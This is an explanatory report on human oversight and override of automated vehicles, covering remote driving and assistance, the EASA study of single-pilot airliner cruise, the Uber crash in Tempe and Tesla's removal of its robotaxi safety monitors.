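# Human oversight and override in remotely operated and autonomous vehicles

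## Who can intervene in a vehicle, and from where

Human oversight of a vehicle means that a person watches a car, aircraft, spacecraft or ship and steps in when something goes wrong. For most of the history of transport, that person was on board as the driver, pilot or helmsman. Computers now do much of the steering, and the overseer can work by radio link from an office hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Some vehicles run with nobody assigned to watch them. An override is a human action that replaces or cancels what the automation is doing, such as turning the wheel or commanding a distant car to stop. Where the person sits strongly affects whether an override is possible and whether it comes in time.

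### Positions a person can hold

An onboard operator drives, flies or steers from inside the vehicle, or can take over at once. A safety driver rides in a self-driving car, watches the automation and steps in when it fails, but their attention tends to drift. A remote driver controls steering and speed from somewhere else, often with a wheel, pedals and several screens. A remote assistant sends information or advice to a car while its automated driving system keeps driving. This system is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within stated conditions.

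In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the car industry's standard vocabulary, distinguished remote driving from remote assistance. Suppose a driverless car stops behind a double-parked vehicle and can pass it only by crossing a double yellow line. Someone in the fleet's operations centre can drive the car remotely, steering it around the vehicle with a joystick and the car's cameras, or can assist remotely by sending instructions for the car to carry out itself.

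*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance by where the vehicle processes the human input. It divides automated driving into sensing, planning and acting. If the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, the software can still check it, replan or reject it, and the person is assisting, even if the input came from a steering wheel. If it goes straight to the controllers or actuators, the person is driving. Some commands, such as ordering a safe stop or switching the automation off, don't fit neatly into either category, and the paper cites a proposal to call these "remote intervention". Assistance dominates in US practice. When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies in early 2026 for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, nearly all answered that their remote staff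 do not drive the cars. The exception was Tesla, whose staff may take control at up to 10 miles per hour.

One person can also supervise many vehicles. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is too few to watch every car at once. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center showed operators mock-ups of a control station for ten aircraft. The operators expected their attention to suffer badly, and the researchers concluded, as Aerospace America reported, that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task". Operators' opinions of a mock-up are weaker evidence than a count of missed faults would be. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, also cautioned that the number of aircraft one person can supervise depends on what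 the operator has to do.

Finally, an uncrewed vehicle has no operator on board, though it may carry passengers. If nobody is monitoring it remotely either, the automation must handle any problem on its own.

### What the driving levels expect of a person

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ mainly in what the human must do. At Level 2 the car steers and manages its speed, but the person is still the driver. According to the SAE chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, that driver must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as safety requires. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving while it is engaged. The person may stop watching the road but must drive when the system issues a request. At Level 4 the system drives within limited conditions and never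 requires a takeover. If the trip cannot continue, the system must bring the car to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the car is guaranteed to be able to pull over by itself. Wendling said a Level 3 car may sometimes do so, but not in every situation, for instance on a bridge with no shoulder. A Level 3 car must still handle sudden emergencies without help, because a person who was not watching cannot take over in a second or two.

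Experts disagree about how remote staff fit into this scheme. Wendling classified a car that relies on a remote driver to get past an obstacle as Level 3. Shi and colleagues describe a German working group's category in which control of a Level 4 car passes to a remote driver for part of a trip and then back to the car. Readers therefore can't tell from the level number alone who has to be ready, or for what.

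The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies each automated task separately in its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), rather than giving the whole aircraft one level of automation. "Assistive" automation helps a pilot who performs the task. "Supervised" automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it, ready to intervene. "Alternative" automation needs no monitoring while it runs, but the pilot may have to perform the task in conditions the automation cannot handle. With "autonomous" automation, the pilot is by design given no means of performing the task, and so cannot override the automation.

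### The steps of an override

To override a failing system, a person has to notice the fault, understand it, have working control of the vehicle, and act correctly in time. A person who completes one of these steps can still fail at the next.

*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analyses 183 occasions on which a safety driver took control from a remote driver in training. The 25 trainees worked for Vay, a company that runs remotely driven cars, and covered 14,292 km in Las Vegas in daylight and dry weather. In 27 cases, a trainee with less than 200 km of remote driving experience braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light, although in 25 of these the trainee had seen it and called it out. Takeovers became much rarer over each trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off, so practice solves part of the problem. The data are better evidence of where remote driving goes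 wrong than of how dangerous it is, because the study has no comparison group of drivers on board and Hans and Adamy could not establish whether each takeover was necessary. Hans also works for Vay.

An operator can have full control of a vehicle without understanding its automation. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, quotes a remote pilot who ordered an aircraft into a holding pattern and saw it turn the wrong way. The pilot overrode it and ordered the hold again, but the aircraft made the same wrong turn. A second correction worked. The pilot had noticed the problem at once and had control throughout, but did not know why the automation was behaving that way.

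### What changes with distance

A pilot on board can hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire, feel turbulence and see ice building up on the windshield. Hobbs writes that a remote pilot relies almost entirely on visual displays, and that the camera view may be as narrow as looking through a soda straw. One remote pilot told him about a stuck throttle that first showed up at the control station as an altitude reading 300 feet above where the climb should have ended. The pilot said that people on board can feel an aircraft level off.

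Remote pilots lose more than the sum of the missing cues, because the senses reinforce one another. Williams (2008) noted in *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that people see a faint flickering light more easily when a sound accompanies it. He compared what onboard and remote pilots can perceive during events such as engine loss, icing and stall, and concluded that remote pilots have more trouble recognising and diagnosing faults.

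Restoring the missing cues does not always help. *Sensational Development* (Darby, 2012) summarises a later simulator experiment by Williams with 32 people, half of them pilots. Added sound improved their responses to engine failures but not to failures of heading control. Some of the pilots noticed the aircraft drifting off its heading and corrected it before any warning appeared, but only in the runs without sound, possibly because an alarm encourages people to wait for it.

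Distance also adds latency, the delay between an event and its appearance on the operator's screen or between a command and the vehicle's response. By satellite, the round trip can take a second or more, which is too long for anyone to reliably hand-fly an aircraft that needs constant correction. Designers therefore put automation on board and the remote pilot supervises it, which brings problems of attention and understanding.

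The link to a remote operator can also fail. Aircraft designers prepare for this with a pre-programmed procedure. For cars, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction site that the automated driving system cannot handle. A remote operator guides the car through, but halfway along the connection degrades. The operator can no longer steer, the automation was not designed for the site, and braking to a halt in the lane may cause a rear-end crash. Brettin and colleagues conclude that a car should go only where some system on board can bring it to an adequate stop without the operator.

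### A simple model

A short formula puts these pieces together. Suppose that faults needing human intervention occur at a rate of L per hour. Let n be the chance that the person notices the fault, a the chance that the person then has working control, and t the chance that the person then acts correctly in time. Understanding the fault counts as part of t. The person stops a share n·a·t of the faults and misses the rest. People also do harm by intervening when they should not, or in the wrong way; call the rate of that harm h. The rate left over is

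R = L(1 − n·a·t) + h

The following table uses invented numbers to show how the formula behaves. L is 0.0001 per hour, or 100 faults per million hours.

| | On board | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the fault (n) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Has working control (a) | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| Acts correctly in time (t) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Share of faults stopped (n·a·t) | 0.902 | 0.412 |
| Faults left over per million hours, before adding h | 9.8 | 58.8 |

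With nobody watching, all 100 faults go uncorrected. The remote operator stops about 41 of them but leaves six times as many uncorrected as the operator on board does. In this example, a perfect connection (a = 1) would reduce the remote operator's uncorrected faults only from 58.8 to 58.0, while raising the operator's chance of noticing a fault to 0.95 would reduce them to 34.8.

A person makes the vehicle safer only if R is lower than L, the rate with nobody there. Cancelling L from both sides gives the condition h < L·n·a·t. With the invented numbers, the operator on board makes the vehicle safer if h is below about 90 harmful interventions per million hours. For the remote operator, who catches fewer faults, the limit is about 41.

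Remote operation also introduces new kinds of mistakes. Hobbs observes that a remote pilot can accidentally disconnect the control station from the aircraft by choosing the wrong frequency, disturbing a cable or getting locked out by a screen lock, which cannot happen with a cockpit. Remote assistants can also give vehicles incorrect information. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on such information when it illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

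The formula treats every fault as equally serious and gives both vehicles the same L, though a vehicle designed to run without a crew may break down more or less often than a crewed one. The value of a must be the chance of control at the moment of the fault, which can be far lower than the link's average because an electrical failure may also disable the radio. Accident records do not supply the missing values. In 2015 the US Air Force lost its remotely piloted MQ-9s at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 flying hours, against 0.41 for its crewed aircraft, but Hobbs attributes part of the higher accident rate of remotely piloted aircraft to uncertified components and a lack of backup systems.

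### What certification assumes about the operator

Certification is formal approval that a vehicle meets the safety rules or, under some legal systems, the maker's own legal declaration that it does. A licence to drive or fly is separate and has its own tests. The FAA framework divides responsibility the same way between the manufacturer, which must design a system that performs its intended function, and the pilot, who must fly safely with that system in whatever conditions arise. A certificated operator, such as an airline, has further duties to support the pilot.

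The two approvals depend on each other. A manufacturer designs for a pilot with certain skills and reactions, and regulators approve the design on that assumption. Pilots also deal with what the designer did not foresee, including failures that nobody analysed. The FAA acknowledges that this becomes difficult or impossible for the pilot once a task is autonomous, and that traditional methods of assessing system failures do not consider the range of pilot behaviour. In terms of the formula, regulators who approved a crewed vehicle assumed certain values of n, a and t, usually without writing them down, and all three change when the operator moves to a distant desk.

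Since 2021, German law has required a Level 4 car to do all of the driving itself and to reach a minimal risk condition unaided. The car's software must also refuse any manoeuvre proposed by the remote "technical supervisor" that would endanger someone. Since December 2025, Germany has also allowed remote driving, under an ordinance that runs for five years. Senator Markey's office found that no US federal standards govern remote assistance. *Automated driving global code greenlit* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was formally approved in June 2026.

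Any accident, attack or approval involving such a vehicle raises four questions. What could the person observe? Did they have working control and enough time to use it? Did anyone catch the failure, or did the intervention itself cause the damage? What had the people who wrote the approval rules assumed the operator would do?

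## One pilot instead of two in an airliner

An airliner has two pilots on board, who monitor each other as well as the aircraft. Manufacturers have asked EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, whether one pilot could sleep during cruise while the other flies alone. EASA commissioned a study led by the Dutch aerospace research centre, with simulator experiments by its German counterpart. In June 2025 the researchers reported that nobody could yet show that this is as safe as having both pilots on duty.

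### The proposal and the two-pilot rule

The proposal is called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). Two pilots would take off, climb, descend and land together. During the cruise, with the autopilot on and no faults or bad weather expected, one would rest while the other flew alone for 120 to 150 minutes. The aim is to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, which now carry extra crew so that pilots can take turns to sleep. A possible later step, single-pilot operations (SiPO), would put only one pilot on board from take-off to landing. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer as the manufacturers in the study's consultation group.

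European rules currently require two pilots on commercial flights in turbojets and in aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) explain in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* that this number comes from the operating rules. The design standard for large aeroplanes requires only a crew sufficient for safe operation, given factors such as workload and how easily the crew can reach the controls. If regulators dropped the operating rule, a manufacturer could in principle seek approval for an airliner flown by one pilot. One reason for the stricter rule is that a large airliner carries ten to a hundred times as many people as the small aeroplanes that one pilot may fly commercially.

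An airline pilot already has sole charge of the aircraft when the other pilot visits the toilet or takes "controlled rest", a nap of at most 45 minutes that a tired pilot may take during the flight. The pilot who napped should then wait 20 minutes before taking the controls again, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. A solo segment would last about three times as long as the longest permitted nap.

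### What the second pilot does

In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared how two pilots and one pilot would handle 25 situations, from a routine radio call to an engine failure. The standard was an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the new arrangement must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. They repeatedly found the same problem, that nobody would be there to check the solo pilot's work.

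Two pilots catch each other's errors by cross-checking. One pilot may read back an air traffic controller's instruction correctly yet set the wrong heading on the autopilot, and the other can spot the mismatch. Software could take over some predictable checks, but Zon and Roelen found no technology that could cover all tasks and decisions. A solo pilot would have to check their own work while still holding the misunderstanding that caused the error.

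The second pilot also notices when the first is no longer fit to fly. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, 90 seconds on average. The project found no instrument that could match a human colleague. Eye trackers may fail in some light or behind sunglasses. Software that checks for odd or missing control inputs has little data in cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that may be too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

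Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US accident data for 1980 to 1989, which include 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and other on-demand flights. These led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. This contrast may overstate the benefit of a second pilot, since charter flights differ from airline flights in many other ways and the data may omit charter pilots' brief illnesses that ended well.

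Sudden collapse is rare, but milder impairment seems common. In the project's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, roughly one solo segment in 200 would include an episode with nobody there to notice it. The figure is uncertain because the survey did not define "subtle" and pilots probably counted ordinary tiredness.

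Some problems would affect the resting pilot too. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask. Healthy pilots also go a little over two hours on average between toilet visits. Simons and Maher (2025) point out that a solo pilot who needed the toilet would have to ask the resting pilot to take over. If the need were urgent, the resting pilot would be alone at the controls while still groggy.

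### Waking up to an engine fire

The first simulator experiment tested how well a crew performs just after one member wakes. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*, put five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany. The ten pilots, all men, arrived at 3:00 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep. At 6:30 the first officer settled down to sleep in his cockpit seat while the captain flew alone. Electrodes on the first officer's face recorded his sleep.

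Two crews completed a solo segment of two and a half hours. For the other three, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later an engine caught fire. The first two crews faced the same fire about 40 minutes after their solo segment ended, when the first officer had had time to wake fully.

The newly woken crews were about as fast as the others at the urgent steps. On average, they pushed the fire button after 1.0 minute, compared with 0.9 for the others, and discharged the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. They took 6.1 minutes to clear the warning from the display, compared with 2.3, but that step is not urgent and one slow crew accounts for most of the gap. But in one of the three newly woken crews, the first officer judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did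 both jobs and checked his own actions as best he could.

These results are weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. The electrodes worked on two of the three first officers whose rest was cut short, and both woke from light sleep, which tends to leave people less groggy than deep sleep. The experiment measured speed, although sleep inertia generally harms accuracy more. Fischer and colleagues had planned for ten crews to fly both versions, but they found only five willing crews in ten months of recruiting, so they ran no statistical tests. They suspect that the lack of payment and the subject's political sensitivity put pilots off.

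The captains who stayed awake may have been the greater concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue while alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. They were also bored, which is also a known problem for people who supervise automated cars. One pilot suggested that in an emergency the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up. Another captain deliberately worked more slowly after the airport closure to give his colleague time to wake up fully. No crew flew the same trip with both pilots on duty throughout, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being alone from the effects of a short night and of going without their usual coffee.

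### A closed airport and two hydraulic failures

The second experiment tested how a solo pilot copes when something goes wrong. Niedermeier and Buch ran it in September 2024 with nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich and reported it in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (2025). The captain left the cockpit and the second pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. The captain waited awake in a briefing room or at the coffee bar and returned about two or three minutes after being called. To simulate recovery from sleep, the captain was not allowed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

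In one scenario, a passenger fell ill on the way to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew reported to the pilot four times as the passenger got worse, recovered and finally became critical. Meanwhile, the weather closed Lisbon, the obvious place to divert. Four of the nine solo pilots called the captain back after the first or second report, and the other five waited until the fourth, when a diversion was unavoidable. Those who called early generally had less to do alone, but pilots said afterwards that on a real flight they might hesitate to wake a captain for what might be a minor illness.

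One pilot flying alone set course for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. He discovered the mistake when the captain returned and they reviewed the decision together, and they diverted to Faro instead, losing a few minutes. In another crew, the returning captain also chose Lisbon at first, having missed a notice about the airport, so a second person in the cockpit does not guarantee that such mistakes are avoided.

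The other scenario took place over the North Atlantic. One hydraulic system overheated about ten minutes after the captain had left, and another lost its fluid just as he sat down again. The solo pilot had to deal with both while the captain was supposed only to watch. All nine pilots switched off the correct pumps. They rated their mental workload at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 for the medical emergency, and two gave the maximum. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because this set off another warning.

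Across both scenarios, solo pilots chose a diversion airport on their own in eight of the 18 runs, and the crew later changed four of those choices. The changes were not all obvious improvements. After the hydraulic failures, three crews calculated their landing distance without counting on the engines' thrust reversers, which still worked. By that calculation, only London, about an hour further away, had a long enough runway. Meanwhile, the aircraft was displaying an instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not tell whether the crews had left out the reversers deliberately, as a safety margin, or forgotten them.

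Six of the nine captains broke the waiting rule during the hydraulic failures and five during the medical emergency, mostly by helping with calculations or decisions. They were wide awake, so the rule must have felt artificial. Captains who had really been asleep would have more reason to obey it, but Zon and Roelen expect many to break it in an emergency. People who have just woken are also poor judges of their own alertness.

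The A350 also made the task easier than it might be in other aircraft. Its displays identified each failure clearly, and its autopilot kept working after both. Several pilots said the same failures would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

### What the researchers concluded, and what they could not test

Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The unresolved problems were fatigue, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks, the pilots' bodily needs and detecting incapacitation. EASA accepted the conclusion but noted that it held within the limits of the research and took the current cockpit design as the reference.

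Manufacturers told the researchers that aircraft for solo cruise would have systems to monitor the pilot, but did not say what these would consist of or how well they would work. They also withheld details of the systems that would help pilots hand over to each other. The experiments therefore tested solo cruise in today's cockpits with improvised procedures. A purpose-built aircraft might do better, or it might do worse than its makers hope, but nobody outside those companies can tell without the details.

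A lack of proof that flying with one pilot is safe does not show that it is dangerous. No crew crashed in the 23 simulator runs, though the A350 runs stopped before landing. Even if every run had ended in a safe landing, the sample is so small that the crash rate in such emergencies could still be as high as about 12%, at the 95% confidence level. Accident statistics from real flights would take a long time to settle the question, because airline accidents are so rare that the effect of a safety change can take up to six years to appear. Regulators require whoever wants the change to prove that it is safe, and that proof was missing here.

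EASA has since turned its rulemaking towards better cockpits for two pilots. Its 2025 safety plan gives priority to developing and evaluating new flight-deck technology in ordinary two-pilot operations. In the longer term, the agency envisages a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness and detect incapacitation. EASA will consider smaller crews only if data from two-pilot flights show that the equipment improves safety. Gilbert noted in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the agency had signalled this approach in January 2025, before the study came out.

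Manufacturers therefore have to show that the equipment works while a second pilot is still in the cockpit. A practical advantage is that researchers could test an incapacitation monitor on these flights and see whether it or the second pilot detected a problem first.

### How often crews catch faults

People who want fewer pilots, or none, often argue from accident records. Wisk, a Boeing-backed company developing pilotless air taxis, cites a Boeing finding that human error accounts for around 80% of aeroplane accidents. Wisk argues that autonomous systems will help eliminate those errors, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current.

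*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), a NASA study, argues that such figures leave out everything people do to prevent accidents. It cites the statistician Abraham Wald, who advised the Allies during the Second World War on where to armour aircraft. Analysts had mapped the bullet holes on returning aircraft and wanted to reinforce those spots. Wald realised that aircraft hit elsewhere had not returned, so the armour belonged where the returning aircraft had no holes. Accident investigators have the opposite gap in their evidence, because they study the flights that went wrong in great detail and hardly look at the millions that went right.

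A US working group on cockpit automation found that an aircraft malfunction required the crew to intervene on 20% of flights. Holbrook and colleagues add that the crew recovered seamlessly in most cases. According to The Air Current, a later paper by Holbrook compared this figure with the accident record and estimated that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every time pilot error contributes to a serious accident.

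*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from ALPA, a pilots' union with an interest in keeping two pilots, gives an accident rate of one in about 629,000 flights for jets worldwide from 2007 to 2016. If human error contributed to 80% of accidents, there was one such accident per 786,250 flights (629,000 ÷ 0.8). Crews handled a malfunction on 20% of those flights, or 157,250.

However, the ratio treats accidents and managed malfunctions as comparable, even though a malfunction may be only a failed pump with a backup. Certification rules require failures that would destroy an aircraft to be extremely rare, so most of the malfunctions that crews handle are probably minor. The important figure is the share that would have ended in an accident if nobody had intervened. No one has measured it, but the table shows what different values would imply.

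| Share of managed malfunctions that would otherwise have become accidents | Accidents prevented per human-error accident |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1,570 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 16 |
| 1 in 157,250 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.16 |

Pilots prevent more accidents than they cause if more than one in about 157,000 of the malfunctions they manage would otherwise have become an accident. That threshold is low, and they probably exceed it. The comparison also favors removing pilots more than it should, because "human error" can include mistakes by mechanics and air traffic controllers, as well as a pilot's failure to rescue an aircraft that was already in trouble. In the previous section's formula, such a failure is a missed fault and does not belong in h, the harm that people do by intervening, because removing the pilot would not have prevented the accident.

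The calculation can also err in the pilots' favor. The 20% figure describes aircraft whose designers expected a pilot to deal with certain faults, some of which more reliable automation could handle alone. The two main figures also come from different sets of flights. So 157,000 to 1 is a poor estimate of how many accidents pilots prevent, but it shows that the 80% figure alone cannot justify removing them.

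Neither number is strong evidence about the effect of going from two pilots to one. The ratio counts every malfunction the crew managed, without separating the two pilots' contributions, and in the A350 simulator solo pilots carried out the immediate steps correctly. The second pilot contributes largely by noticing the other's mistakes, such as the diversion to a closed airport. To estimate this contribution, researchers would need to know how often one pilot corrects the other on ordinary flights and how serious the mistakes would have been if uncorrected. Airlines rarely collect such data. Holbrook and colleagues found that existing reporting systems concentrate on events that reduce safety, and that pilots and controllers seldom report their own successful interventions because they regard them as part of the job.

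## Safety drivers in Uber's and Tesla's self-driving cars

In autumn 2017, Uber cut the crew of its self-driving test cars from two people to one. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking down towards her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Tesla later started a robotaxi service with a safety monitor in each car, and began removing the monitors in 2026.

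### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was traveling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
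| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
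| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and begins a one-second delay | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; sounds an alarm and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would stay in that lane. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's safety drivers routinely met such pedestrians and had trained for them.

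Uber added the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make a car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a crash required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited one second before braking so that it could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. Uber relied on the safety driver to handle the emergency, but the software did not alert her during that second, in which the car travelled about 60 feet. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

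The NTSB thought the safety driver could have prevented the crash by watching the road. The car was still leaving a curve when the radar first detected Herzberg, so even an attentive driver might have missed her then. From 3.9 seconds before impact, the road ahead was straight and the view clear. Stopping took about 2.1 seconds of full braking, which left an attentive driver between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, depending on when she first came into view.

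The safety driver was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. Records from a video service showed that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data did not support this.

### What Uber had removed

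Uber's test cars had previously carried a second person, who sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, checking the car's route and noting anything unusual. Uber combined the two jobs by giving the safety driver a tablet for these notes, which let it run more cars with the same staff. The NTSB found that this added to the safety driver's work and removed a safeguard. A second person busy with a laptop might also have failed to see Herzberg, but would almost certainly have noticed the driver streaming a television show.

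Uber's system also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car would have avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, got a similar result on a closed track with a moving dummy: a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

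Uber switched the factory system off because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which commands took priority, and left the factory system on. It also dropped the one-second delay, put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and limited tests to 25 mph.

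The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against inattention contributed, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

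The order of that list is debatable. Uber's policy forbade phone use, and following a show is a choice, unlike fatigue. But Uber seldom checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its drivers, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, retraining nine and dismissing nine. With so few checks, the real number was probably higher, so replacing one careless employee would not have solved the problem.

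No regulator had tested Uber's assumption that its safety drivers would watch the road. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for tests of self-driving cars. The federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them. The NTSB recommended making these assessments compulsory and judging them partly on how a company keeps its safety drivers attentive.

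### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

People's attention declines during a long watch in which little happens, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Uber expected its safety drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. It recommended a break after two and a half hours of continuous driving but required one only after four and a half.

Safety drivers can also monitor the automation less carefully as they come to trust it. The NTSB uses the term "automation complacency" for the poor monitoring that develops when people rely on a system. Researchers have found it in air traffic control and in simulated industrial plants, and have found that people miss failures more often when failures are rare. Each uneventful hour gives a safety driver more reason to expect that nothing will happen. The safety driver in Tempe had completed the same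 route 73 times with the automation driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

The Uber safety driver's case looks more like misplaced trust in the car than fading attention. Her show was already streaming when the car left Uber's garage, and she looked away from the road for 26.5 seconds about 15 minutes into the drive. The NTSB ruled out fatigue. More frequent breaks probably would not have helped her much, though they might help a driver who starts a shift intending to watch the road.

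A safety driver's complacency can cancel much of the benefit of better software. In a hypothetical example, software has 100 dangerous faults per million miles, and the driver corrects every fault they notice. If the driver notices 90% of them, 10 go uncorrected. Engineers then reduce the faults to 10 per million miles, but the driver grows to trust the software and notices only half, leaving 5 uncorrected. The tenfold reduction in faults has only halved the number that go uncorrected. If the driver stops watching altogether, all 10 go uncorrected, the same number as before the software improved.

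Safety drivers also need time to take over. The crew of an airliner in cruise often has minutes to do so, but in a car the whole event may last a few seconds. On the Tempe trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, an alarm warned the safety driver that the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

If the safety driver had needed the same three seconds to react with Herzberg ahead, and the car another 2.1 seconds to stop, the alarm would have had to sound 5.1 seconds before impact. At that moment the software had just classified Herzberg as an unknown object outside the car's path, which gave no grounds for an alarm. The driver might have reacted faster in an emergency, and even late braking would have reduced the speed or given Herzberg time to get clear. But an alarm works only if the software recognises the danger, and the safety driver was there mainly for dangers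 that it did not recognise.

### Tesla takes the monitors out

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Accounts differ on where the monitors sat. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* places them in the passenger seat during two early crashes, while Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places them behind the wheel in the same crashes. This matters because a monitor in the passenger seat may see a hazard but have no brake pedal.

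Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, but in mid-March it still had only one car running without one, as Electrek's *Tesla reports another 'Robotaxi' crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) reported. The whole service was small, with about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston, according to an independent tracker that Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) cited that July. Electrek added that Tesla still kept someone in the car on faster roads.

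Tesla's move away from safety monitors then sped up. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by 20 August. On 3 September, Tesla announced that its cars had driven one million miles without a monitor, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That month it also launched the Cybercab, a model designed for driverless service. In October, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated that a complaint covered about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, though they may not all have been carrying passengers on any given day.

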